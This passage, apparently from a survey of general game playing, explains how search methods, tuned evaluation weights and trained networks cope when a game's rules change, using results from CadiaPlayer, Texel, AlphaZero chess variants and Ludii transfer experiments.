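The program does its computation during play, and every move of every rollout calls the forward model. A slow rule language therefore makes the program play worse. Björnsson and Finnsson matched two otherwise identical UCT players in four games and gave one twice as much time per move. The player with more time won 63 to 78 percent of the games, so a forward model that ran twice as fast should bring a similar gain.

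An agent that can play a new game immediately may still play it badly. In reversed tic-tac-toe, random players make the same moves as before, so each average payoff becomes 100 minus its old value. The centre now averages 25, a corner 33 and the middle of a side 40, yet the centre is the only opening that guarantees X a draw. Random play and Fluxplayer's fuzzy evaluation both rank it last because neither accounts for how a careful opponent would continue.

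MCTS can correct this error because the selection formula gradually replaces random replies with good ones inside the tree. The program can store the whole tree for tic-tac-toe, but in a larger game most of each rollout takes place outside the tree, and the time for a move may run out before the correction reaches the root.

### CadiaPlayer and the competition

Cluneplayer won the first general game playing competition in 2005 and Fluxplayer won in 2006, both with evaluation functions derived from the rules. CadiaPlayer, which had no evaluation function, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. *Simulation-Based Approach to General Game Playing* (Finnsson and Björnsson, 2008) presented CadiaPlayer as a departure from the earlier design. A derived evaluation function can make a program pursue the wrong objective, as Cluneplayer did in the 2006 final.

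The finals involved only a handful of games, so luck played a part. The 2007 preliminaries are better evidence because they included more than 40 different games. In their second half, which used somewhat more complex games, CadiaPlayer took over 85 percent of the available points, while its closest competitors all scored well under 70 percent. But the programs also differed in speed and many details, so these results cannot show how much of the lead came from MCTS.

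Other teams soon adopted the method. Ary, which won in 2009 and 2010, was already using simulations in 2007 and added UCT in 2008. By 2008, Clune's program could choose between minimax and simulation depending on the game's properties. Genesereth and Björnsson called MCTS the most significant improvement in the field and wrote in 2013 that almost every general game player used some version of it.

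Björnsson and Finnsson also measured how much the selection formula adds to plain rollouts. They ran 250-game matches in eight games with ten seconds per move. Against a player that chose moves uniformly at random throughout each rollout and stored no tree, UCT's win rate ranged from 77 percent in Othello to 93 percent in Connect Four and checkers. Against a player that stored a tree but lacked the UCT bonus, it ranged from 69 to 89 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the formula, although storing the tree also helped.

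### Positions with one saving move

Random rollouts overrate a move when the opponent has only one good reply to it. Björnsson and Finnsson give an example from Breakthrough, in which pieces move forward on a chessboard and the first player to reach the far row wins. Black can advance a piece to a square where White can capture it, and any other reply lets Black force a win. If White has 20 legal moves, a random reply misses the capture 95 percent of the time, so the advance looks excellent even though it loses a piece.

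If this position is in the tree, the selection formula eventually leads the search to the capture. But the program keeps no record of positions in the random part of a rollout, so the same mistake there keeps producing misleading payoffs. Go programs avoid such mistakes by using patterns of forced replies that people write or programs learn in advance, whereas a general game player has to learn these patterns during the match.

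CadiaPlayer does this by recording the average payoff of each move across all the positions in which it has occurred. The capture in the Breakthrough example is likely to be good wherever the same threat appears, even if other pieces stand elsewhere. Let Q_h(a) be this average for move a. Where the program has no better information, it chooses a move with probability:

P(a) = e^(Q_h(a)/τ) / Σ_b e^(Q_h(b)/τ)

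The sum runs over all legal moves b, and a smaller τ makes the program favour moves with high averages more strongly. With CadiaPlayer's τ = 10, a program choosing between moves that average 70 and 50 picks the better one 88 percent of the time. An untried move counts as 100, so the program soon tries it. The program learns these preferences from the current rules, so it has no outdated preferences after a rule change.

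The table shows how often the version with learned preferences beat the version with random rollouts. The margin of error is at most about six percentage points.

| Game | Wins with learned preferences (%) |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 88.8 |
| TCCC, a mixture of four familiar games | 75.6 |
| Othello | 59.0 |
| Pentago | 56.0 |
| Checkers | 55.4 |
| Amazons, small board | 55.0 |
| Quarto | 50.6 |
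| Connect Four | 49.2 |

The gain is clear only in the top three games. Othello suits the method because taking a corner or an edge square is good in many positions. In Connect Four and Quarto, few moves are good regardless of the position. Breakthrough prompted the idea. In that game the preferences also shortened the rollouts, so the agent could run up to three times as many in the same time.

### Games that random play rarely finishes

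Rollouts work best when every move brings the game closer to its end, as in Othello, where each move fills a square. In chess-like games, two random players can move back and forth for a long time. Björnsson and Finnsson saw this in Skirmish, a game from the competition. The program completes fewer long rollouts in the same time, and their results depend less on the position where they began.

Suppose a move limit turns 98 percent of rollouts into draws. A move that wins all of the other 2 percent averages 51, while a move that wins half of them and loses half averages 50. With C = 40, UCT would give the better move only about 111 of the first 200 tries.

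Stopping rollouts early saves time, but the program then needs a way to score an unfinished game. The master's thesis *Game-Specific vs. Generalized MCTS Approaches* (Savary–Kerneïs, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments with Ludii, stopping after zero or four moves without an evaluation reliably predicted poor play. An evaluation derived from the rules could provide the missing score.

### Guided UCT

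Walędzik and Mańdziuk combine the two approaches in *An Automatically-Generated Evaluation Function in General Game Playing* (2014). Their program builds a new evaluation function before every match and uses it to score rollouts that it stops early. They call the method Guided UCT.

Like Clune's program, it starts with expressions from the rules. It generalises them by replacing constants with variables, and specialises them by replacing variables with constants, which can turn a count of all X's into a test for an X in the centre. It also takes differences between similar features, such as the number of X's minus the number of O's. This gives 4,343 candidate features in checkers and 28,163 in chess.

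To choose among them, the program typically generates 100 short sequences of positions by random play and runs up to ten rollouts from the end of each. It then calculates the correlation c between each feature and the player's final score, along with its own version of Clune's stability measure:

S = TV / (TV + 10 × SV)

TV is the feature's variance across all the sequences, and SV is its average variance within a sequence. The program ranks features by the smaller of |c| and S, keeps the best 30 and gives each a weight of c × S. It then adds a constant equal to the player's average score. The resulting evaluation has the same form as a hand-parameterised one, but the program chooses the features and weights. The process took a few seconds for Connect Four, about half a minute for checkers and up to two minutes for chess.

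At each position in a rollout, the program has a 10 percent chance of stopping and returning the evaluation instead of a final payoff, so only about 12 percent of rollouts would continue past 20 positions. Walędzik and Mańdziuk considered other uses, such as setting the initial values of new moves in the tree or biasing the random moves, but early stopping worked best in their initial tests.

They compared Guided UCT with plain UCT in five games, allowing 1 to 60 seconds per move. Stopping rollouts early saves time whatever value the program returns, so they also tested whether the evaluation itself mattered. They did this with an opponent that stopped rollouts in the same way but scored every unfinished game as a draw. The last two columns give the results on a scale where 100 means Guided UCT won every match and −100 means it lost every match.

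| Game | Guided UCT against plain UCT | Against draw scoring, 5 seconds | Against draw scoring, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Clearly better | 44 | 54 |
| Checkers | Clearly better, by less with more time | 85 | 85 |
| Connect Four | Better, by a smaller margin | 56 | 36 |
| Connect5, five in a row on a small board | Slightly worse, varying with time | 25 | 43 |
| Othello | Clearly worse with more time | 25 | −11 |

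The evaluation helped most in chess, where plain UCT has too many moves to sample well. In checkers, its advantage shrank with longer thinking times, as extra rollouts made plain UCT stronger. A sample evaluation for Othello gave weight to corners and borders on only one side of the board, much like the lopsided corner weights in Clune's evaluation. Walędzik and Mańdziuk had tried 13 games and included Othello because it gave their worst result, so the table does not show how often the method helps.

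Alpha-beta search with the same evaluation beat Guided UCT in checkers and Connect Four, where the evaluation was fairly reliable and the search could look six moves ahead in ten seconds. In chess it could look only three or four moves ahead in the same time, and Guided UCT was stronger. The better search method for a new variant therefore depends on the number of moves, the speed of the forward model and the quality of the evaluation.

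### Predicting settings for an unseen game

MCTS also has settings, including the selection formula, how it chooses moves in rollouts and how it backs up results. The best settings vary between games, so a rule change can make the old ones unsuitable even though the program still runs. Savary–Kerneïs investigated whether a model could predict good settings from a game's properties in Ludii, such as the size and shape of its board.

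The thesis reports two sets of 2,000 planned tests, each set covering about 800 different games. Each test in the first set changed one component of standard UCT, and each test in the second changed several. A test consisted of 100 matches against standard UCT, with between 0.2 and 2 seconds per move. On results held out from training, the best models explained 67 percent of the variation in scores for single changes and 43 percent for combinations. Their average errors were 0.10 and 0.13, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Near an even score, an error of 0.10 corresponds to about 70 Elo points, which is too large to distinguish between settings of similar strength.

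More training data helped little by the end, which suggests that the descriptions lacked important information. Two games can have similar boards and pieces but differ greatly in how often a single mistake decides the result. According to Savary–Kerneïs, the best single predictor in the earlier Ludii experiments was the first player's advantage in random play. A program can measure this for a new variant only by playing it.

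The thesis also reports that a model identified the best agent for each game only 28 percent of the time. It describes those agents as MCTS variants, but the data come from *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2025), which tested 29 alpha-beta players with different evaluation functions. The 28 percent therefore measures how well the model chose an evaluation function. Several players tied for first place in 370 of the 1,085 games, so the choice of a single correct answer is partly arbitrary.

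Weak predictions can still save some testing. Stephenson and colleagues developed a procedure that looks for the best agent in each game through trial matches, choosing the matches that could most affect the overall result. Savary–Kerneïs started this procedure from the model's predictions. When each prediction counted as one trial match, the procedure chose better early on and could still correct wrong predictions, but a wrong prediction could keep it from finding the best agent when the predicted favourite began with the weight of 50 matches.

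## Hand-chosen features with adjustable weights

Derived evaluation functions and random rollouts both start over when the rules change, but a hand-parameterised evaluation can keep its features and change only the weights. Because the evaluation is a sum, a programmer can change one weight without changing the others, as in reversed tic-tac-toe. If nobody knows the right weights, a computer can estimate them from games played under the new rules.

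### Fitting weights to results

The usual method is logistic regression. It treats the evaluation as a forecast of the result and converts the score V of a position into a probability of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

A score of 0 means a 50 percent chance, 1 means 73 percent and −1 means 27 percent. The procedure looks for the weights that make the recorded results most probable. Let r be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. One simple version goes through the positions and changes the weight of each feature f by:

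step size × (r − p) × f

Training raises a feature's weight if positions where the feature is high lead to wins more often than the current weights predict. After enough passes through the data, the weights normally settle on a single best set, whatever their starting values.

Buro's *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* brought logistic regression to game playing. In tournaments between versions of a world-class Othello program, logistic regression gave better results than two other statistical methods. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, this work dates from 1995, and the method became popular in computer chess after Peter Österlund explained a version of it in 2014.

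Österlund, in *Texel's Tuning Method*, describes fitting about 400 weights in the chess program Texel. The data came from 64,000 fast games that the program had already played against versions of itself, which supplied about 8.8 million positions. Österlund minimised the average squared error of the forecasts:

E = (1/N) × Σ [Rᵢ − 1 / (1 + 10^(−Kqᵢ/400))]²

N is the number of positions and Rᵢ is the result for White, with a draw counting as one half. The program calculates the score qᵢ, in hundredths of a pawn, after following any captures to a quiet position. The constant K sets the scale. With Österlund's value of 1.13, a one-pawn lead corresponds to an expected score of about 66 percent.

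To fit the weights, the program raises one weight by one unit and keeps the change if E falls. Otherwise it tries lowering the weight. It then moves on to the next weight, and stops when no single change reduces E. This usually took less than six hours on a 16-core computer. Successive rounds of tuning added about 100 Elo points to Texel, although Österlund could not tell whether the method was especially good or the original weights especially bad.

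### A chess evaluation in a losing game

The following example uses invented numbers to show what refitting can do. A chess program has three features: material in the usual points, legal moves, and pawns next to the king. Each is measured as the player's total minus the opponent's. Its programmer wants it to play Antichess, in which a player must capture whenever possible and wins by losing all their pieces. The king can be captured like any other piece.

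| Feature | Old weight | Material reversed | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Legal moves | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Pawns next to the king | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Suppose that the program can choose between three positions:

| Position | Material | Moves | King's pawns | Old score | Reversed score | Refitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +4 | +1 | **1.60** | −0.80 | 0.33 |
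| B | −3 | −8 | 0 | −1.60 | **0.80** | −0.90 |
| C | −1 | +6 | −2 | −0.50 | 0.30 | **0.94** |

With the old weights, the program chooses A and keeps the pieces it should be losing. With the material weight reversed, it chooses B, where it has lost the most material but has few moves available to force further captures. With the refitted weights, it chooses C, which combines a small material deficit with many available moves.

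As an example of fitting, suppose the program reached position A with its old weights and lost. It had forecast an 83 percent chance of winning, so r − p is −0.83. With a step size of 0.01, the material weight falls from 0.40 to 0.375 and the weight on moves falls from 0.05 to 0.017. Both weights drop because a single game is not enough to determine which feature caused the error. Over several hundred games, other positions separate the two effects, because players with many moves and little material keep winning.

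### How many games a few weights need

A rough formula shows why a few hundred games can be enough. If the features vary independently and most games are fairly even, the standard error of a weight is about:

2 / (σ√n)

Here n is the number of games and σ is the feature's standard deviation. If σ is 4 for material, 6 for moves and 1 for the king's pawns, the standard errors after 400 games are 0.025, 0.017 and 0.10. The refitted material weight of −0.10 is therefore four standard errors below zero, so its sign is fairly certain. The weight of 0.03 on the king's pawns is indistinguishable from zero. A programmer could set it to zero, since protecting the king has no purpose in Antichess.

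The formula uses the number of games because positions from the same game share one result. Texel's data contained about 140 positions per game, but Österlund treated the 64,000 games as independent evidence and judged them more than enough for 400 weights. That is 160 games per weight, close to the 133 in the example.

Extra weights reduce accuracy when data are scarce. A forecast's log loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual result. A standard approximation in statistics is that fitting k weights to n games raises the average log loss by about k/(2n) above that of the best possible weights. Three weights and 400 games give an increase of 0.004, and Texel's 400 weights and 64,000 games give 0.003. With 400 weights and only 400 games, the formula gives 0.5, which is large given that forecasting 50 percent for every game has a total loss of 0.69. The approximation is unreliable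 at that extreme, and it does not apply to large neural networks, which can predict well with more parameters than training examples. It does capture the trade-off for a short weighted sum, where a few weights can be fitted with few games but even their best values leave some error that more games cannot remove.

In 1998 remarks included in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*, Don Beal found that chess piece values settled into a consistent order after about 500 games of self-play. There are hundreds of values for each type of piece on each square, and these could take much longer to settle.

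Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver report even faster learning in *KnightCap*. Their chess program started with sensible piece values and a weight of zero on every other feature. After each game, it adjusted the weights to bring its evaluations closer to later evaluations and the final result. Its rating on an internet chess server rose from about 1650 to 2150 in 308 games over three days. *TDLeaf(lambda)* describes a run that started with worse weights, in which the rating rose only from about 1260 to 1540 in more than 1,000 games. A regression on a fixed set of games can recover from bad initial weights, but a program that learns as it plays also uses its weights to choose moves, so they affect the games it learns from.

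### Piece values under nine rule changes

Measuring how much the weights shift when the rules change requires strong games in variants that few people have played. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, produced such games with AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. They trained a network from scratch for standard chess and for each of nine variants, using one million training steps per network. Each variant kept the board and starting position but changed a single rule, such as whether players may castle or how pawns move. They then generated 10,000 games per variant at one second per move.

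AlphaZero's own evaluation is a neural network with no explicit piece values. Tomašev and colleagues therefore fitted a much simpler function to the results, g = tanh(w·d). The list d contains a constant and the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and w contains the weights. The tanh function is the logistic curve stretched to run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Dividing every weight by the pawn's gives values in pawns. They changed most in the variants that give pawns extra moves:

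| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Pawn-back: pawns may step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo: pawns may also advance two squares from the third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo: pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways: pawns may step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

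The other five changes had less effect. They were a ban on castling, a ban on castling for the first ten moves only, pawns that advance only one square at a time, a win for forcing stalemate, and permission to capture one's own pieces. Under these rules, a knight was worth between 2.95 and 3.14 pawns and a queen between 8.96 and 9.85.

Measured in pawns, the other pieces lose over a third of their value in Pawn-sideways, mostly because the pawn itself is worth more. Raising only the pawn's value in standard chess, from 1 to 1.7, would make a knight worth 1.79 pawns, a bishop 1.96, a rook 3.31 and a queen 5.59. These figures are close to the fitted ones, so changing one number would correct most of the material evaluation. The new values also match AlphaZero's play. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, reports that the program often favours giving up a knight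 or bishop for two pawns in this variant, which would normally be a bad trade in standard chess.

A rule change can affect more than the value of material. In a small sample of longer Pawn-sideways games, AlphaZero won every game as White against the Chigorin Defence, an opening that is playable in standard chess. Both sides have the same pieces at the start of that opening, so changing the piece values would not reveal the problem.

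Training the ten networks that generate the games takes far more computation than fitting the five weights, but games between weaker players can be enough for a rough estimate. *Comments on piece values*, a blog post on the chess server Lichess, describes a test in which the chess engine Stockfish searched ahead as normal but scored each position with a random number. Logistic regression on the resulting games gave values of 1.83 pawns for a knight, 2.18 for a bishop, 3.56 for a rook and 5.09 for a queen. These values are too low, but their order is right. A program with no piece values could therefore play a new variant to get first estimates, then use them to play stronger games that give better estimates.

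### Piece values from human games

People have played several chess variants often enough for researchers to fit weights without an engine. In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) fitted a logistic regression to positions from Lichess games between people, one per game. The regression included the players' ratings, because stronger players are more likely to win material and better at using it. Pav also excluded positions in which the next move was a capture, since a player who seems to be a knight ahead may be about to lose that advantage. This raised the estimated value of a knight in standard chess from 147 to 195 rating points.

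Lichess ratings use the same scale as Elo, so an extra knight worth 195 points roughly triples a player's odds of winning. In Atomic chess, where a capture also removes the capturing piece and every neighbouring piece except pawns, an extra knight is worth 41 points and raises the odds by only about a quarter. Chess960 shuffles the pieces in the starting position, and Horde gives White 36 pawns against a normal army.

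| Value in rating points | Standard | Chess960 | Atomic | Antichess | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 56 | 71 | 22 | −49 | 60 |
| Knight | 195 | 222 | 41 | −38 | 146 |
| Bishop | 214 | 245 | 55 | −58 | 157 |
| Rook | 316 | 341 | 106 | −51 | 219 |
| Queen | 658 | 713 | 222 | −67 | 562 |
| Turn to move | 3 | 2 | 0 | −54 | 16 |

The table omits the additional value that passed pawns have in the first three columns. A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can stop from promoting. The last row counts in favor of the player whose turn it is.

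The Antichess column shows why reversing the signs of the usual piece values would not be enough. The signs would be right on average, but a queen would count nine times as much as a pawn, while its fitted value is only 1.4 times as large. The king, which can also be captured in this game, is worth only about 2 points. Having to move is worse than having an extra queen. If the players are otherwise level, the turn makes a difference of 108 points because it counts once for each side.

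Some piece values also change sign during the game. An extra rook is worth −80 points between the fifth and tenth moves, but 98 between the 45th and 50th. An extra bishop goes from −68 to 21, while an extra knight stays negative throughout. Early on, an opponent can offer a bishop or rook one piece after another, and the capture rule forces it to take them. Late in the game, a mobile piece helps its owner control what happens. A strategy guide on the Chess Variant Pages treats material as usually good in losing chess, and the king as particularly useful for control. Pav's averages come from ordinary players in random positions, so skilled players may still be able to make extra pieces useful.

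Estimates for the same variant can also disagree. *Finding the value of pieces*, the blog post that *Comments on piece values* follows up, applied logistic regression to 100,000 positions from games by Fairy-Stockfish. In standard chess, it valued a rook at 4.9 pawns and a queen at 9.8, close to the traditional figures. In Atomic chess, it valued them at 2.7 and 5.6, compared with Pav's 4.9 and 10. Part of this difference must come from Pav's separate values for passed pawns, which lower the basic value of a pawn and so make the other pieces look more valuable. Engines may also use pawns better than people do.

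A piece's measured value also depends on the method used. Pav also removed pieces from the starting position and had Stockfish play both sides. A rook was then worth only about 3.6 pawns and a queen 4.9, even in standard chess. Pav could not explain these low values. *PAWN* (2026), which also relies on removing pieces, obtained similar values of 3.77 and 5.14. Games between programs of the same kind are probably the best source for a program's weights, because other players may exploit the same advantage better or worse.

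### What the features leave out

An evaluation's features limit how much refitting its weights can improve it. In Antichess, White can force a win by opening with the king's pawn one square forward, but moving the queen's pawn one square instead gives Black an easy win. After either move, all 32 pieces remain and it is Black's turn, so an evaluation based only on piece counts and the turn gives both positions the same score, whatever its weights.

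A fixed weight also assumes a feature has the same effect in every position. *PAWN* found that once a player is behind by a knight or bishop, further losses change the expected result less and less. The logistic curve produces some of this flattening, because a losing player has little winning probability left to lose. But pieces can also interact in ways that a sum of piece counts doesn't capture. *Comments on piece values* found that having both bishops is worth about half a pawn more than the two bishops' separate values combined. A programmer can add a feature for the pair, but each added feature requires more data.

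The training games may not reflect the knowledge a feature requires. Österlund's example is an endgame with a bishop and knight against a lone king, which a skilled player can win. If the program cannot win it, all its games with this ending are draws, and the fitted weights will favour scoring it as a draw. The evaluation can therefore get worse even as it predicts the program's own games more accurately.

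Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) had programs learn piece values through self-play in Crazyhouse, Atomic chess and Suicide chess, a form of losing chess. In Crazyhouse, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The learned values differed greatly from those of standard chess and generally outperformed the hand-chosen values in earlier programs for these variants. They also found that adding a feature for each piece on each square helped in practice.

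This approach still depends on people knowing which kinds of feature to add. In *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) note that writing strong features by hand for each of the hundreds of games in the Ludii system would take too much programming. They instead use local patterns that apply to many boards, such as a move that completes a line of five or traps an enemy piece between two others. Training then determines how strongly each pattern encourages or discourages a move. The patterns guide the search and do not evaluate whole positions, but a system can generate new ones without a programmer for each game.

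### Old weights in seven variants

Gu and Yuan, in *EngineLab*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested which features carry over between seven chess variants. Their 11 features include material, mobility and king safety. Agents with different combinations of features played each other in tournaments. Gu and Yuan then calculated each feature's Banzhaf power index, a measure from the theory of voting. If v(S) is the score of an agent with the set of features S, the index of feature i is:

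B(i) = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)] over all sets S that lack i

The index is positive if adding the feature helps on average and negative if it hurts. It changed sign between variants for six of the 11 features, and the top-ranked feature differed in five of the seven variants. Weights that worked in one variant could therefore favor harmful features in another.

Gu and Yuan also tested agents that started learning one variant with preferences from another, running each of the 42 ordered pairs of different variants five times. Preferences from a structurally similar game helped, but those from a game with an inverted objective reliably made the agent do worse than one that started from scratch, an effect called negative transfer. The time needed to learn good strategies also varied tenfold between variants, so the time a repair takes depends on the game.

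These results concern which features to include and provide little evidence about exact weights. According to the documentation of tianyi-gu's *EngineLab* code repository, each agent gives all its features equal weight and uses a simple search that does not follow captures to a quiet position. A feature that looks harmful under these conditions might help with a smaller weight or a deeper search. The repository also lists a separate feature for having less material than the opponent, intended for games like Antichess. Agents with only positive weights need this feature because they cannot give the ordinary material feature a negative weight.

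Gu and Yuan asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rank the features for each variant from the rules alone. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the tournament results, meaning it put about 54 percent of pairs in the right order, barely better than guessing. The model relied too heavily on what matters in standard chess. Newer models have shown a related weakness when choosing moves. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two models from early 2026, on 200 positions where the best move in standard chess is a severe blunder in Atomic chess. The models' moves reduced their winning probability 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under Atomic rules as under standard rules. Greater reasoning effort made this loss smaller. These figures do not describe average play, because Co and Konuganti selected positions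 where habits from standard chess lead to bad moves.

Weights on hand-chosen features don't adapt to a rule change on their own, but a programmer can see what each one rewards or penalizes and reset it. In Texel, for example, fitting produced a penalty of 1.28 pawns for a white queen on either of two squares deep in Black's position. Österlund suspected that queens usually reached these squares by taking a "poisoned" pawn, a capture that lets the opponent win back a pawn with a rook. If so, the penalty reflected how queens got there and would be wrong for a queen that arrived safely. In a variant without that trap, a programmer could delete the penalty. Such corrections become harder as the evaluation grows. KnightCap eventually had 5,872 features, too many for anyone to check one by one after each rule change.

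### Choosing a heuristic from a game's description

*General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* uses data from other games to learn which feature to use in a new game, which avoids fitting weights for it. Stephenson and three colleagues used 695 games from Ludii and 13 general heuristics, such as material, mobility and closeness to the centre. Each heuristic had a positive and a negative version, so an agent could aim for more pieces or for fewer. The agents searched only two moves ahead and played at least 100 games with each applicable heuristic.

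Material with a positive weight had the highest average win rate, 62 percent, and was the single best heuristic in 181 games. With a negative weight it averaged 40 percent but was still the single best in 12 games. Across all the heuristics, a negative version was the single best in 91 games, or about 13 percent of the total. A program that always assumed more pieces, more moves or a more central position to be good would miss the best heuristic in a substantial minority of games.

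The researchers then trained models to predict each heuristic's win rate from the ludemes in a game's description. Ludemes are Ludii's keywords for game concepts, such as "Line" or "Piece". To test a model on a game, they trained it on the other 694 games. The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Always use positive material | 62.1 |
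| Use the heuristic the random forest predicts | 71.0 |
| Use the best heuristic for each game | 78.7 |

The random forest closed a little over half the gap between the fixed choice and the best possible one. It needed no trial matches in the new game, although its training data required at least 100 matches for each heuristic in every other game. Many games in Ludii are related, so the training data may have included close relatives of a test game. The result is therefore more relevant to variants of known games than to entirely new kinds of game. Combining heuristics would probably give stronger play, but the researchers left choosing the weights to future work.

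The model also cannot detect some simple rule changes. Numbers in a game's description do not count as ludemes, so changing the target from three in a row to four, or enlarging the board, can leave the model's input unchanged. It would then recommend the same heuristic for both games.

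## Trained networks on rules they were not trained for

A programmer can adapt a hand-parameterised evaluation to new rules by changing individual weights, but cannot do this with a trained network. Options for the network include using it unchanged on the new game (zero-shot transfer) and training it further on that game (fine-tuning). How well either works depends on which parts of the network the new rules affect.

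### Where new rules break a network

A network for a board game usually receives a position as a stack of grids called channels. In tic-tac-toe, one channel could mark the squares that hold an X and another the squares that hold an O. If a variant adds neutral stones that block a square for both players, it needs a third channel, and the trained network has no weights for it. The program can leave that channel out, but then blocked squares and empty squares look the same in the network's input.

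Moves can cause a similar mismatch, because a policy network has one output for each possible move in its game. In the tic-tac-toe variant with sliding marks, the output for the centre gives the probability of marking that square but cannot specify which mark should slide there. A value network avoids this problem because it returns a single number in any game. Plaat notes that AlphaZero's trained weights do not carry over between games. A network trained for shogi (Japanese chess), for example, cannot play Go well.

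Even if the network's inputs and outputs fit the new game, the game can produce positions unlike the training data. In Chess960, for example, most opening positions never occur in standard chess. A network trained only on standard chess has not learned to evaluate these positions, so its outputs for them may or may not be accurate.

When only the objective changes, as in reversed tic-tac-toe, all the channels and moves still fit, but the value network still predicts results under the old objective. Its predictions also reflect the style of play in its training games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network trained by self-play, notes that the value output approximates a position's value under self-play and is not an objective assessment. On puzzles where the network's policy output missed the winning move, its value output gave an average winning probability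 of only 21.6 percent.

### What search can correct

AlphaZero and similar programs combine a network with MCTS. The value network replaces the rollouts, and the policy network influences which moves the search tries. In each position, the program selects the move with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for move a in position s. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached after that move, on a scale from −1 to 1. As in UCT, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and c is a constant.

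The forward model keeps the program's moves legal whatever the network outputs. Given enough time, search can also overcome a poor policy network. Suppose the old network gives move A a probability of 0.99 and move B a probability of 0.01, but B is better under the new rules. If the positions after A have a value of 0, and untried moves also count as 0, the program first tries B after about 100 tries of A. If the positions after A instead have a value of 0.3 and the exploration constant c is 1.5, this takes about 580 tries. Once the program has tried B, the higher values it finds there lead it to try B again.

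A consistent error in the value network is harder to correct. If the network gives −0.5 to positions after B that are really worth 0.5, the program drops B. A deeper search collects more values with the same error, and averaging them doesn't remove it, though it would partly cancel random errors. The search gets correct values only where it reaches the end of the game, which in a large game happens mostly in the last few moves.

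Search makes a network play much better under the rules it was trained on. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaZero's rating in standard chess was 1777 Elo when it played its policy network's top-ranked move, 1992 when it used only its value network, and 2470 with 400 MCTS simulations per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design, was rated 2292 with its policy network alone, 2418 with its value network alone, and 2858 with search. A rule change that makes the value network unreliable could reduce this gain.

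### Moving networks between Ludii games

*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) reports a large set of transfer experiments in Ludii. The networks output both a policy and a value, and they accept different board sizes. The remaining task was to match one game's channels with another's.

Some channels have an obvious match in the old game, such as the one for whose turn it is. The method matches each piece type to the old type with the same name or, if there is none, to the one whose rules have the most similar description in Ludii's language. It then copies the trained weights to the matching channel. The weights for a new channel with no match start at zero for a zero-shot test and at random values before fine-tuning.

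The method also has to match moves between the two games. In a game where players only place pieces, such as Go, Ludii's encoding has one output per square for ordinary moves. In a game where pieces move, it has 49 per square, one for each combination of seven horizontal and seven vertical distances. All distances of three or more squares in one direction count as the same. To transfer a network from a placing game to a moving game, the method copies the single output 49 times, so the network cannot yet distinguish between those moves. Almost no knowledge of moves carries over in the opposite direction.

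This matching compares what the channels record and ignores the rules. In Hex, players fill cells on a board and try to connect their own two opposite sides. In Misère Hex, a player who makes that connection loses. All the channels of the two games match, although the games have opposite objectives.

Soemers and colleagues trained a network on each game variant for 20 hours, using 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores. They then transferred each network to every other variant of the same game, for a total of 150 transfers across nine games. Each transferred network played 300 games against the network trained for the new variant, with both sides running 800 search iterations per move. With 300 games, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about six percentage points. To test fine-tuning, they trained each transferred network for another 20 hours on the new variant and repeated the match. They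 also tested transfers between different games, and the lower half of the table includes some of these results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Zero-shot score (%) | Score after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 19×19 | 100 | 100 |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 11×11 | 0 | 45 |
| Breakthrough, 8×8 | Breakthrough, 10×10 | 77 | 93 |
| Breakthrough, 8×8 | Breakthrough, hexagonal board | 1 | 55 |
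| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0 | 98 |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97 | 87 |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0 | 36 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Connect6 (six in a row) | 37 | 95 |
| Diagonal Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0 | 6 |

Transfer to a larger board often succeeded without further training. Of the 54 transfers that only enlarged the board, 25 scored above 50 percent, meaning the network from the smaller board beat the one trained on the larger board. None of the 54 transfers to a smaller board did so. Part of this difference comes from the opponents. Every network trained for 20 hours, but games take longer on large boards, so the networks for those boards completed fewer rounds of training. A score of 100 percent on the 19×19 board may therefore reflect a poorly trained opponent more than the strength of the transferred network.

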